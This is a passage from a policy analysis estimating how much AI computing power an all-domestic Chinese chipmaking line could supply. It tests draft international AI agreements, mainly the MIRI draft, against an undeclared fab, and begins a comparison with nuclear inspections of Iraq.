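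At high volume, sharing one source among several scanners would help the inspector. All the scanners would have to be near the ring, so an inspector who found one would find the others nearby. A meter on the ring's lasers could show when EUV light was available, and the inspector could use the measured EUV power to calculate an upper limit on how many wafers the whole site could expose. With plasma sources, the inspector would have to find and monitor each scanner separately, possibly in different cities.

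Sharing one ring among several scanners would help an evader who already had a research ring. Once the first scanner worked, the evader could add a second or third without a new light source, so purchases of lasers and tin equipment would no longer reveal the expansion. Deng and colleagues note that one ring could in principle hold several radiators, the undulators that produce the EUV light. An inspector would therefore have to treat spare radiators and unused vacuum pipes as potential scanner capacity, even if the site had no scanners yet.

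## How much AI computing power an all-domestic line could supply

China makes its AI chips on imported scanners, and a line built only from Chinese tools would currently make no AI chips. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to Congress, estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than the 90 nm generation, which dates from 2004. If the first 25 of the domestic Aishengna scanners passed qualification and a third of them printed AI chips, they could supply roughly the computing power of 860,000 Nvidia H100s a year, about as much as Huawei's estimated output for 2026. But outsiders know so little about the scanner that the real figure could be a twentieth of that or, at the extreme, ten times as much.

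### What SMIC and Huawei make now

SMIC has two processes in the 7 nm class, N+2 and the denser N+3. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is half the density of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips, Rubin.

Estimates of how many such wafers China makes differ by more than a factor of two. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts current output at under 20,000 a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) projected that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*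 cites a UBS estimate of 30,000–50,000 for all Chinese lines at 28 nm and below, which would leave much less for 7 nm.

Part of the gap may be the difference between the fabs' capacity and their actual output. It's also hard to tell from outside which fab makes what. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One is under US sanctions for making advanced chips, while the other officially makes only older ones.

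Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025, and the SemiAnalysis team rejects a much lower reported figure of 200,000. But many of the chips contained foreign silicon. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and its 2024 and 2025 shipments would have needed only about 2 million. Huawei could therefore have shipped hundreds of thousands of chips in 2025 even if SMIC had made very few of them.

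Forecasts for 2026 vary more. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a target of 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips, in line with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's own expectations. Half of Epoch's total is a version with slower, more easily available memory, which Patel and colleagues considered unsuitable for leading AI models.

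TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that SMIC's N+3 process works for phone processors but that its yields are too low for large data-centre chips. Huawei seems to have responded with smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its main chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI attributes the change mainly to yield and says that one version of the 950 was already in mass production in early 2026. TechInsights may still be right that the process makes little commercial sense, but a state that wants the chips can cover the cost of the defective ones.

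SMIC also uses its wafers for other chips. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and still couldn't meet demand, which was mostly for chips other than AI processors.

### From scanners to wafers

The number of wafers that a group of immersion scanners can support depends on how many exposures the machines make and how many each wafer needs:

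$$\text{wafers per month} = \frac{\text{scanners} \times \text{wafers per hour} \times \text{hours} \times \text{utilisation}}{\text{immersion exposures per wafer}}$$

Suppose 25 scanners each expose 100 wafers an hour and run half the time, and each wafer needs 35 exposures. In a 30-day month, which has 720 hours, they could support 25 × 100 × 720 × 0.5 / 35, or about 25,700 wafers. That is more than Nikkei's figure for all of China's advanced production, but it assumes that every scanner is used for AI chips, and the other inputs are uncertain too.

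SMIC would get about 8 of the 25 scanners planned for 2026 and 2027 if the three reported customers, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, shared them equally. This is the middle case. The low case is 4, which assumes that SMIC uses half of its scanners for 28 nm chips. The high case is 16, which assumes that Hua Hong also uses its share for AI chips. That is possible, since heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts that Hua Hong will reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.

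CXMT could also take more than a third of the new machines. Tom's Hardware reports that it is heading for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and that lithography, rather than factory space, limits its growth. Memory prices have risen so steeply that even a slow scanner with poor overlay would be worth having. Commercial incentives alone could therefore send most of the new machines to memory fabs.

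**Wafers per hour.** Aishengna hasn't disclosed its scanner's speed. The high case is 175, which ASML's best immersion scanners reached in 2010. The middle case of 100 and the low case of 50 are assumptions about a less mature machine. An article copied into *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a defence forum, claimed that SMEE's immersion scanner processes 150 wafers an hour and that SMEE had shown it at a Shanghai exhibition in March 2026. The figure of 150 is not usable evidence. Another member, PopularScience, attended the exhibition and saw only a model of a dry scanner. PopularScience also called what is apparently the same article wildly inaccurate and said that the original publisher had deleted it.

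**Utilisation** is the share of the month in which a scanner exposes wafers that will become finished chips. SMEE claims that its dry scanners operate more than 92% of the time, but a scanner in working order can still be waiting for wafers or printing test patterns. The assumed values for the three cases are 25%, 50% and 80%.

SMIC hasn't published its number of **exposures per wafer**. The high case uses ASML's count of 34 steps for a 7 nm process without EUV, since fewer exposures mean more wafers. N+3 has tighter wiring than SMIC's earlier 7 nm process and probably needs more exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in total for a 7 nm chip, but that includes coarse layers that a dry scanner can print. The middle case assumes 40 immersion exposures and the low case 60.

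| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners printing AI chips | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Wafers per hour | 50 | 100 | 175 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 60 | 40 | 34 |
| Wafers per month | 600 | 7,200 | 47,400 |

The high result is slightly above the SemiAnalysis estimate for SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025. It is best treated as a ceiling, because the formula probably overstates what any scanner can do. By the same calculation, about nine ASML machines could expose all 45,000 of SMIC's wafers if they ran at 300 wafers an hour for 80% of the time. Yet China bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire. Most of those went to other kinds of fab or into reserve, but the gap is so large that real scanners must also lose a lot of time that the formula ignores. For example,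 a fab may keep certain machines for certain layers to protect overlay, and leave them idle when those layers have no wafers waiting.

### From wafers to H100-equivalents

The Ascend 950 is the natural chip to use for this estimate because Huawei designed it around SMIC's limitations. The usual approximation for the number of dies of area $S$ on a wafer of diameter $d$ subtracts the partial dies lost at the edge:

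$$\frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

This gives about 143 dies per 300 mm wafer for a 400 mm² die, and about 80 for the older 665 mm² die. At 80 to a wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would hold only 1.6 million of the older dies even if none were faulty, so the SemiAnalysis article is mistaken in saying that they could produce "millions" of Ascend dies a month. The article's figure may be for a year.

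Three published figures suggest how many of the 143 would work:

- **Low case, 20%.** Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that about 20% of the largest dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, a rival of Huawei, are good.
- **Middle case, 35%.** Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. The simple yield model $Y = e^{-AD}$ then implies 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre, and 35% of 400 mm² dies would escape them.
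- **High case, 57%.** SemiAnalysis has put SMIC's defect density at about 0.14, according to Tom's Hardware, roughly double that of TSMC's comparable processes.

All three figures describe chips made with ASML scanners. A domestic scanner with worse overlay would probably produce poorer results, so even the low case may be too high.

Each Ascend 950 needs two good dies, and some chips fail during packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80% survive packaging in its model of earlier Ascend chips, and this estimate uses the same figure for all three cases. A wafer then yields about 11, 20 or 33 finished chips.

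The last step converts chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 950 reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. This measure leaves out memory and software, and since Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, the real difference is probably larger.

| | Low | Middle | High |
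|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 600 | 7,200 | 47,400 |
| Share of dies that work | 20% | 35% | 57% |
| Finished chips per wafer | 11 | 20 | 33 |
| Ascend 950s per year | 82,000 | 1.7 million | 18.6 million |
| H100-equivalents per year | 41,000 | 860,000 | 9.3 million |

These totals assume that the fab uses every wafer for AI chips. Patel and colleagues note that SMIC uses only a small share of its advanced capacity for Ascend chips, because smaller phone processors are more profitable. A government running a secret fab could ignore profit.

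Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At the same yield of 20 chips per wafer, that takes around 4,500 wafers a month. Both Nikkei's and SemiAnalysis's figures for SMIC's capacity would cover that, so Huawei's output can't be used to determine which figure is right.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, gives these totals in H100-equivalents a year:

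| Input changed | With its low-case value | With its high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scanners (4 or 16) | 430,000 | 1.7 million |
| Wafers per hour (50 or 175) | 430,000 | 1.5 million |
| Utilisation (25% or 80%) | 430,000 | 1.4 million |
| Yield (20% or 57%) | 490,000 | 1.4 million |
| Exposures per wafer (60 or 34) | 580,000 | 1.0 million |

The number of scanners SMIC receives, from 4 to 16, affects supply slightly more than any other single input. But speed, utilisation and yield all depend on how well the scanners work, so they are likely to rise or fall together, and their combined effect is far larger. Eight scanners would supply about 120,000 H100-equivalents a year if all three had their low values, and 3.9 million if all three had their high values.

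Yield could also fall far below the low case. If each of the 40 exposures on a domestic scanner spoiled 5% of the dies that an ASML scanner would have printed correctly, only 13% of those dies would survive all 40, and the middle case would shrink from 860,000 H100-equivalents to about 110,000. If each exposure spoiled 10%, fewer than 2% would survive, leaving about 13,000 H100-equivalents. An engineer comparing single layers might consider the two loss rates fairly similar, because the gap in yield becomes large only as losses compound over many exposures.

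A verifier can learn little from a count of domestic scanners without some measure of their performance. Overlooking ten bad scanners might not be a serious error, but overlooking a single good one would be, because one scanner at the middle values could support 900 wafers a month and about 108,000 H100-equivalents a year.

At the same rate of 900 wafers a month per scanner, China would need about 111 domestic scanners working full-time on advanced logic to reach its target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month, and more than 550 others to add the further 500,000 planned by 2030. At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need over five years to build enough for the first target alone. The plans must therefore depend mainly on imported scanners, or on domestic scanner production growing much faster than anyone has reported.

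### Why scanners in qualification supply almost nothing

None of the three cases applies to 2026, and probably none applies to 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that the first machines are for validation, not volume production. In The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, the source who identified Aishengna says the scanner still needs testing.

ASML machines would still print most layers of the chips made during qualification, so none of those chips would be all-domestic. If the new scanner were eventually accurate enough for 30 of the 40 exposures, an all-domestic fab would still produce no chips, because no domestic machine could print the other ten. The formula doesn't show this, since it treats all exposures as equally difficult.

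A partly qualified domestic scanner would still help an ordinary Chinese fab. Eight such scanners, at the middle values, would make 288,000 exposures a month. If they took over the easier layers, SMIC could reserve its ASML scanners for the difficult ones and produce up to 7,200 more wafers a month. This increase could come years before China had an all-domestic line, and an inspector who estimated SMIC's output from ASML's records would miss it.

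The other tools could also limit production. Tom's Hardware quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, as saying the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting machines, so the new equipment might not form working lines in 2026. A fab limited to Chinese tools would be more exposed to this problem.

Epoch AI doubts that domestic efforts to make advanced lithography machines will succeed before 2030, and AI Futures Project's median date for a commercially viable 7 nm scanner is 2035. A state-funded fab could reach the middle case earlier, but it would need eight scanners good enough for the most difficult layers, and no public evidence shows that China has one.

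### Domestic EUV after 2030

EUV would change the calculation mainly by reducing the number of exposures, from 34 to 9 by ASML's count. The real saving may be smaller. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison in which a 7 nm process without EUV needs about 19 masks for multi-patterning, and TSMC's first process with EUV still needs about 10. The following estimates use ASML's 9, so they may overstate EUV's benefit.

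Suppose that in the early 2030s China had five EUV scanners with 40 W light sources. By the Harbin team's benchmark of 200 W for 100 wafers an hour, each would expose about 20. If they worked 30% of the time, the fab could process

$$\frac{5 \times 20 \times 720 \times 0.3}{9} = 2{,}400 \text{ wafers a month}$$

At the middle case's yield, five slow EUV scanners would supply about 290,000 H100-equivalents a year, less than eight ordinary immersion scanners would. China's first EUV machines might therefore add little to its supply of AI chips.

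Ten EUV scanners that exposed 100 wafers an hour and worked half the time could support 40,000 wafers a month, or about 4.8 million H100-equivalents a year. If EUV also let Chinese fabs match the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, a die of the same size would hold twice as many transistors, and the total could approach 10 million. However, a denser process would need more exposures, which would cancel some of the gain. If China developed EUV at ASML's pace, it would not have such a fleet until around 2040.

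### Compared with China's stock and world supply

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts the central figure at roughly a third of China's total and 3% of the world's, which implies totals of about 2 million in China and 22 million worldwide.

Epoch AI's estimate is better to use here than the very different one from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a CSIS paper, projected that China would have 4.6–4.8 million AI chips at the end of 2025. That figure counts chips instead of computing power, and many of the chips were weakened versions that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. China's imports of one such model, the H20, cost almost $18 billion but amounted to only about 220,000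 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch. CSIS also assumed 1.9 million Ascends over 2024 and 2025, but SemiAnalysis later counted 1.3 million.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All-domestic line, low case | 41,000 a year |
| Five early EUV scanners | 290,000 a year |
| All-domestic line, middle case | 860,000 a year |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 a year |
| China's stock, end of 2025 | about 2 million |
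| Ten mature EUV scanners | 4.8 million a year |
| All-domestic line, high case | 9.3 million a year |
| World stock, end of 2025 | about 22 million |
| Nvidia's output, 2026 | 23 million a year |

A middle-case line would take a little over two years to match China's 2025 stock. A low-case line would add 2% a year to that stock, which is far less than the uncertainty about smuggling. Even the middle case amounts to less than 4% of Nvidia's output for 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which would cut that share to less than 1%.

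In the high case, the line's output would exceed 9% of Nvidia's 2028 output. But there probably wouldn't be enough Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory to turn all the line's processors into finished AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory made in China could support only about 1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei's output that year.

Comparisons with Nvidia are relevant to whether China could keep up in an open race. Under a treaty that stopped or limited chip production everywhere, Nvidia's output would fall too, and a secret line would account for a growing share of the new supply. Some treaty proposals also set very low limits. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence would put clusters above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring, and two wafers from the middle-case line would yield enough chips for such a cluster. The agreement would also cap training at 10²⁴ operations.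 The chips from a year of low-case production could perform that many in about nine hours if they ran at 40% of their peak speed.

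## Draft AI agreements tested against an undeclared domestic fab

The most detailed draft AI agreement would make a secret line of Chinese chipmaking tools illegal in several ways, but it gives other governments few means of finding one. Most of its provisions work only if someone has already identified the fab, equipment sales leave a record abroad, or the host government lets inspectors in.

### How the proposals control new chips

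Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and divide verification into three problems. An agreement has to keep monitored data centres within the rules, bring every newly made chip under monitoring, and find chips that are already hidden. They conclude that the proposals concentrate on monitored data centres and give less attention to new and hidden chips.

The fullest treatment of chip production is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published in November 2025. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring. Under Article VI, the technical body would monitor plants "determined to be producing or potentially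 producing AI chips" and follow each chip from fabrication to a declared data centre. Plants that it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap annual production, so that no country could build up spare capacity and then leave.

Article VI is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Parties could normally sell AI chips to one another, but any sale or transfer of equipment for making them, even within China, would need the consent of both the United States and China. According to the notes, this is because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep producing them for many. Article VIII would restrict research into better ways of making AI chips.

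The notes to Article VI describe the supply chain as "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and EUV scanners and high-bandwidth memory also come from very few companies. The notes say that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips, but that monitoring existing production still "seems quite feasible". Another version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has notes that make the same argument without mentioning China's supply chain. The argument is about existing fabs that other governments know of, so it doesn't show that a country with its own toolmakers would find it hard to add a secret one.

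Only three of the eight proposals include fab inspections, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's tables: those of Scher and Thiergart, Wasil and colleagues, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). Two others, the MIRI draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), control exports of fab equipment, so none of the eight has both. The MIRI draft requires monitoring at fabs but leaves the methods to an unwritten annex, which may be why it isn't listed in the tables as including inspections.

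### The thresholds and what they mean for a fab

Four of the eight proposals say how much computing power would break the rules. Besides the MIRI draft and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, these are *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten list their limits, which count the total operations used to train a model and the size or speed of a group of chips:

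| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Hardware regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² operations | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 100 H100-equivalents |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 1,000 H100-equivalents |

The last two hardware limits are converted from 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, at the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion a second. Those two proposals would also ban hardware above roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

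A wafer from the middle-case domestic line yields about 10 H100-equivalents, so the three regulated amounts correspond to about 2, 10 and 100 wafers. A commercial fab processes more than 100 wafers a day. By the MIRI draft's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level of training, but 1,000 would take less than 12 days, so about 100 good wafers could be enough for a serious violation.

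The number of chips a violator needs may also fall. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability to a third of its previous level each year. After three years at that rate, a fab would need to make only one twenty-seventh as many chips to support the same capability. The draft's restrictions on AI research are meant to stop this trend.

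### Which provisions depend on foreign suppliers

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes three ways a state could make chips secretly and suggests checks for each. The state could underreport a declared fab's output, which inspectors could detect with instruments on the fab's machines or power supply. It could also install undeclared machines there, which inspectors could look for by comparing the building with its design. These checks would work equally well if the fab used Chinese tools.

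For a wholly undeclared fab, it suggests looking for signs of construction, mainly from satellites, and monitoring fab suppliers' sales of machines and materials. If the suppliers are Chinese, the second check depends on access to Chinese companies' books. The table below applies the same question to the main provisions:

| Provision | Does it depend on foreign suppliers? | What it needs if the tools are Chinese |
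|---|---|---|
| Export controls on fab equipment | Yes | It has nothing to restrict |
| Comparing declarations with equipment sales | Yes, at present | Reliable records from Chinese toolmakers |
| Consent for equipment transfers within a country | No | Someone to report the transfer |
| Monitoring at chip plants | No | Someone to identify the plant |
| Monitoring of memory and packaging | Partly | Access to Chinese memory and packaging plants |
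| Limits on chipmaking research | No | Auditors, interviews or informants |
| Satellite images | No | A way to tell what a fab makes |
| Whistleblowing | No | Insiders willing to take the risk |
| Challenge inspections | No | Evidence, and the host's consent |

### Following one secret line through the MIRI draft

Suppose China joins the agreement and declares every fab that uses imported scanners. It then equips one more line, which it does not declare, with Chinese scanners that no foreign company sold or services. This scenario assumes the scanners are good enough to make AI chips, which no public evidence yet shows.

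China's declaration would probably go unchallenged. ASML's records would match the declared fabs, which might make other governments more confident that the list was complete. Monitors would not visit the undeclared line under Article VI, because nobody outside the programme would have "determined" that it existed.

The first real chance to detect the line would come while the scanner maker was building its machines. Article VI also covers "key inputs to chip production", which could include a scanner factory. But the only example the notes give of equipment to monitor first is EUV machines, and SMIC makes AI chips without EUV. If the annex added immersion scanners, monitors at Aishengna could count them as they left the factory. Without that count, the company could build 20 scanners and report only 16.

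Enforcing the limits on research might reveal the project earlier, since a toolmaker still improving its scanner would have to hide that work too. The draft suggests placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations and interviewing researchers, but these measures are meant mainly for AI research. For AI hardware, it estimates that the main companies employ about a million people, and suggests monitoring the companies instead of individuals because small rogue groups would struggle to build a fab alone. A state programme would have far more resources. If the scanner already worked when the agreement began, the limits on research would come too late.

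China would next deliver the scanners to the secret line. This would legally require American consent, but a government breaking the agreement wouldn't ask for it. It might not even have to hide the delivery, because Article VI leaves transfers within a country unrestricted if the equipment is for advanced chips other than AI chips. A fab could buy an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips and later use multi-patterning to print 7 nm AI chips on it. The delivery would be legal, and the violation would begin only when the fab changed its process. To close this gap, the annex would have to define AI chipmaking equipment by what a machine can do instead of by its declared use.

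Satellites would probably detect the building, but identifying it as an AI chip fab would be much harder because China has many legitimate fabs making older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs among the ordinary factories whose steady power use makes a data centre harder to pick out. China could also put the production line inside a declared 28 nm fab. Inspectors might find it there by comparing the rooms with the plans, but only if the technical body visited fabs that supposedly made no AI chips.

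Once the line was running, it would need hundreds of kinds of parts and materials. Foreign photoresist makers might notice unexplained orders, at least until Chinese resist was good enough to replace theirs. Employees would know more, and the MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and require other countries to offer them asylum. These protections explicitly cover suppliers and contractors. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and include chip production among the things these methods could verify. The EUV project in Shenzhen gives some support to this view, since two people described it to Reuters despite its use of false names and isolated teams, but they did not do so until months after the prototype was finished.

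The finished processors would also need memory and packaging, which Article VI would monitor separately. This is probably the draft's best protection against an undeclared logic fab, because inspectors could notice missing memory without knowing where the processors came from. To avoid detection this way, China would have to also hide a memory line and a packaging line, use stockpiled memory, or design a chip around slower memory. It could also divert a small amount of memory from a declared plant by reporting good stacks as defective. Article V closes a similar loophole for AI chips by treating broken ones as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, but it has no such rule for memory that was never built into an AI chip.

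The completed chips would have to go into an undeclared data centre. The MIRI draft rates five methods as very useful for detecting a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents in another country: mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking, inspections, black-market monitoring and whistleblowing. In this case the government wouldn't report the cluster, the chips would have no sales records, and they would never pass through the black market. That leaves inspections and whistleblowing, and inspectors would need to know where to look. The draft argues that even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, but a programme supplied by a secret domestic fab would not have done so.

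Devices that report a chip's location, which Scher and Thiergart suggest building into new AI chips, wouldn't help either, because the secret fab could leave them out. China could also divide the chips among several small sites and still use them for one large training run.

If the United States found evidence, such as satellite images and a defector's account, and filed a formal complaint, China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The United States could then request a challenge inspection, but the Council must approve it by consensus, and China has a seat on the Council, so it could block an inspection of its own fab. If the Council did approve, China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and other governments could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Even if China had no veto, the draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each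 country, and the inspected country must approve the team.

Blocking the inspection would make the accusation more credible without confirming it. Article XII would then allow the United States to respond without the Council's prior approval, using sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. But the United States would need credible evidence that the activity was aimed at superintelligence, which is hard to show from a fab alone. American leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected violation and using force over an uninspected fab.

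### Could a covert fab make frontier AI chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten consider this threat remote. They write that covert fabs today "cannot produce frontier AI chips" because fabs capable of making them are too complex and too large to build secretly, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. They offer no calculation to support the claim, but they cite the same concentrated supply chain as the MIRI notes and add TSMC's dominance of advanced packaging.

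Koopmanschap and Barten are right that complexity makes a secret fab hard to build if all its equipment is Chinese. McGuire estimates that such a fab would be limited to roughly the 90 nm generation. But a covert fab could also use stockpiled imported scanners, like the several hundred DUV machines that Fedasiuk and Torres expect to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies for China in 2026. A fab using these machines would be hard to build secretly partly because ASML knows how many it sold and to whom. Koopmanschap and Barten's claim will therefore become weaker as Chinese scanners improve, even if building a fab remains just as complex.

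The claim also depends on what "frontier" means. David Feith reports in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. If "frontier" means equal to Nvidia's newest chips, even China's declared fabs can't make frontier chips, so the claim has no bearing on secrecy. But the agreements would limit total computing power, and a violator could use more of the weaker chips. About 32 Ascend 950s would match the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

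The size of a covert fab depends on how many chips the violator needs. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs become feasible as the threshold falls, because a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. But even a fab that makes 100 wafers a year needs every type of machine in the process, along with clean air, pure water and engineers who know how to run it. A lower threshold would simplify the process only if it let the violator use older, less efficient chips, which would take more silicon and electricity for the same computing power.

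The claim also depends on governments enforcing the rules at home. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any fab that can't be tracked, which they say is feasible because there are so few advanced fabs. In the scenario above, the government that is supposed to halt the fab is also hiding it, and Koopmanschap and Barten say they don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

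They nevertheless expect hidden data centres to become undetectable before hidden fabs do. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, by their large cooling systems. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 might go undetected if its owner conceals it. A fab able to supply any of these would be bigger and easier to see, so data centres will probably become impossible to find before fabs do. It is less certain that they will also become impossible to identify first, because a fab making AI chips can look like one making chips for cars.

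Fabs are just as urgent a problem despite this order. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip comes under monitoring, inspectors need to search for hidden data centres only when the agreement begins. An undeclared fab would keep supplying new hidden data centres, so the search could never end. It would also undermine their rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which they get by subtracting the chips that can be traced to owners from the number produced. That leaves about a million chips unaccounted for, but a secret fab's chips wouldn't be in the production figures. An agreement depends more on finding the fab that supplies hidden data centres when the data centres themselves are harder to find.

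Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips once thresholds fall. It would make sense to start tracking equipment earlier in China, while Aishengna makes only a few scanners a year and an inspector could still account for each one.

### Estimates of how long covert production would take

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites. The plan assumes untrackable computing power would take ten years to become feasible.

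If the remaining 1.5% applied to the world's stock at the end of 2025, it would be about 330,000 H100-equivalents. The low-case domestic line would take eight years to make that many, so chips missed in the initial count would be the larger problem for most of the agreement's first decade. The middle-case line would make that many in less than five months.

The ten-year window would end in 2036 if counted from 2026. That is close to 2035, the same group's median forecast for a commercial Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm production, but it is unclear from the summary whether the two are connected. If the window depends on that forecast, it may be too long, because a secret fab could start earlier with scanners that aren't commercially viable.

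The MIRI draft also says that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and their supply chain, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild the infrastructure. It does not propose dismantling them, on the grounds that monitoring should work and the benefits of existing AI are worth keeping. In either case, a country that had hidden a complete production line before the agreement began would have far less to rebuild.

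A fuller estimate would combine the line's starting date and output with the chance of discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that a low-case line had a 20% chance of exposure each year. It would have about a 51% chance of running undetected for three years, by which time it would have made about 123,000 H100-equivalents. Doubling the yearly chance of exposure to 40% would cut the 51% to 22%. But under limits as low as the MIRI draft's, the first few hundred wafers could be enough for a violation. The chance of detecting the line during construction therefore matters much more than the chance in any later year.

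## Nuclear inspection after Iraq and Iran made equipment at home

Iraq and Iran both learned to make uranium enrichment equipment that other governments had hoped to keep from them through export controls. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to a few percent uranium-235, and bombs use about 90%. The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states with civil nuclear programmes don't make bomb material. It missed Iraq's enrichment programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. It later monitored the workshops in Iran that made enrichment equipment, until Iran ended the arrangement.

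### Iraq's electromagnetic separators

An electromagnetic separator turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a magnet. The radius of each atom's path rises with the square root of its mass, so the two kinds of uranium follow slightly different curves:

$$\sqrt{\frac{238}{235}} \approx 1.0064$$

Iraq's larger machines had a beam radius of 120 cm, so after half a turn the two streams landed about 15 mm apart, in separate collectors. The method is slow and uses a lot of electricity, but it produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb (Gsponer 2001, *Iraq's calutrons*). The United States later gave it up for more efficient methods, and export-control lists came to focus on those methods, including centrifuges.

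Such separators need large iron magnets, vacuum chambers and power supplies, most of which ordinary heavy industry can make. Iraq reverse-engineered power supplies and imported some other components. exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement* calls Iraq's procurement strategy "highly successful" in advancing the programme and keeping it secret. Gsponer says he realised in 1979 that Iraq had chosen this method, but he wrote his report on it only in 1995, after inspectors had found the machines.

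Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that the inspection system of the time concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. According to Physics Today (1992), Tuwaitha also housed secret experiments on electromagnetic separation, centrifuges and plutonium, while Tarmiya and a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat were meant for industrial-scale separation. After the war, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, vice chairman of Iraq's atomic energy commission, repeatedly told inspectors that Iraq had followed all the safeguards rules for its reactor, but compliance there would not have revealed the separators.

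### How inspectors found them

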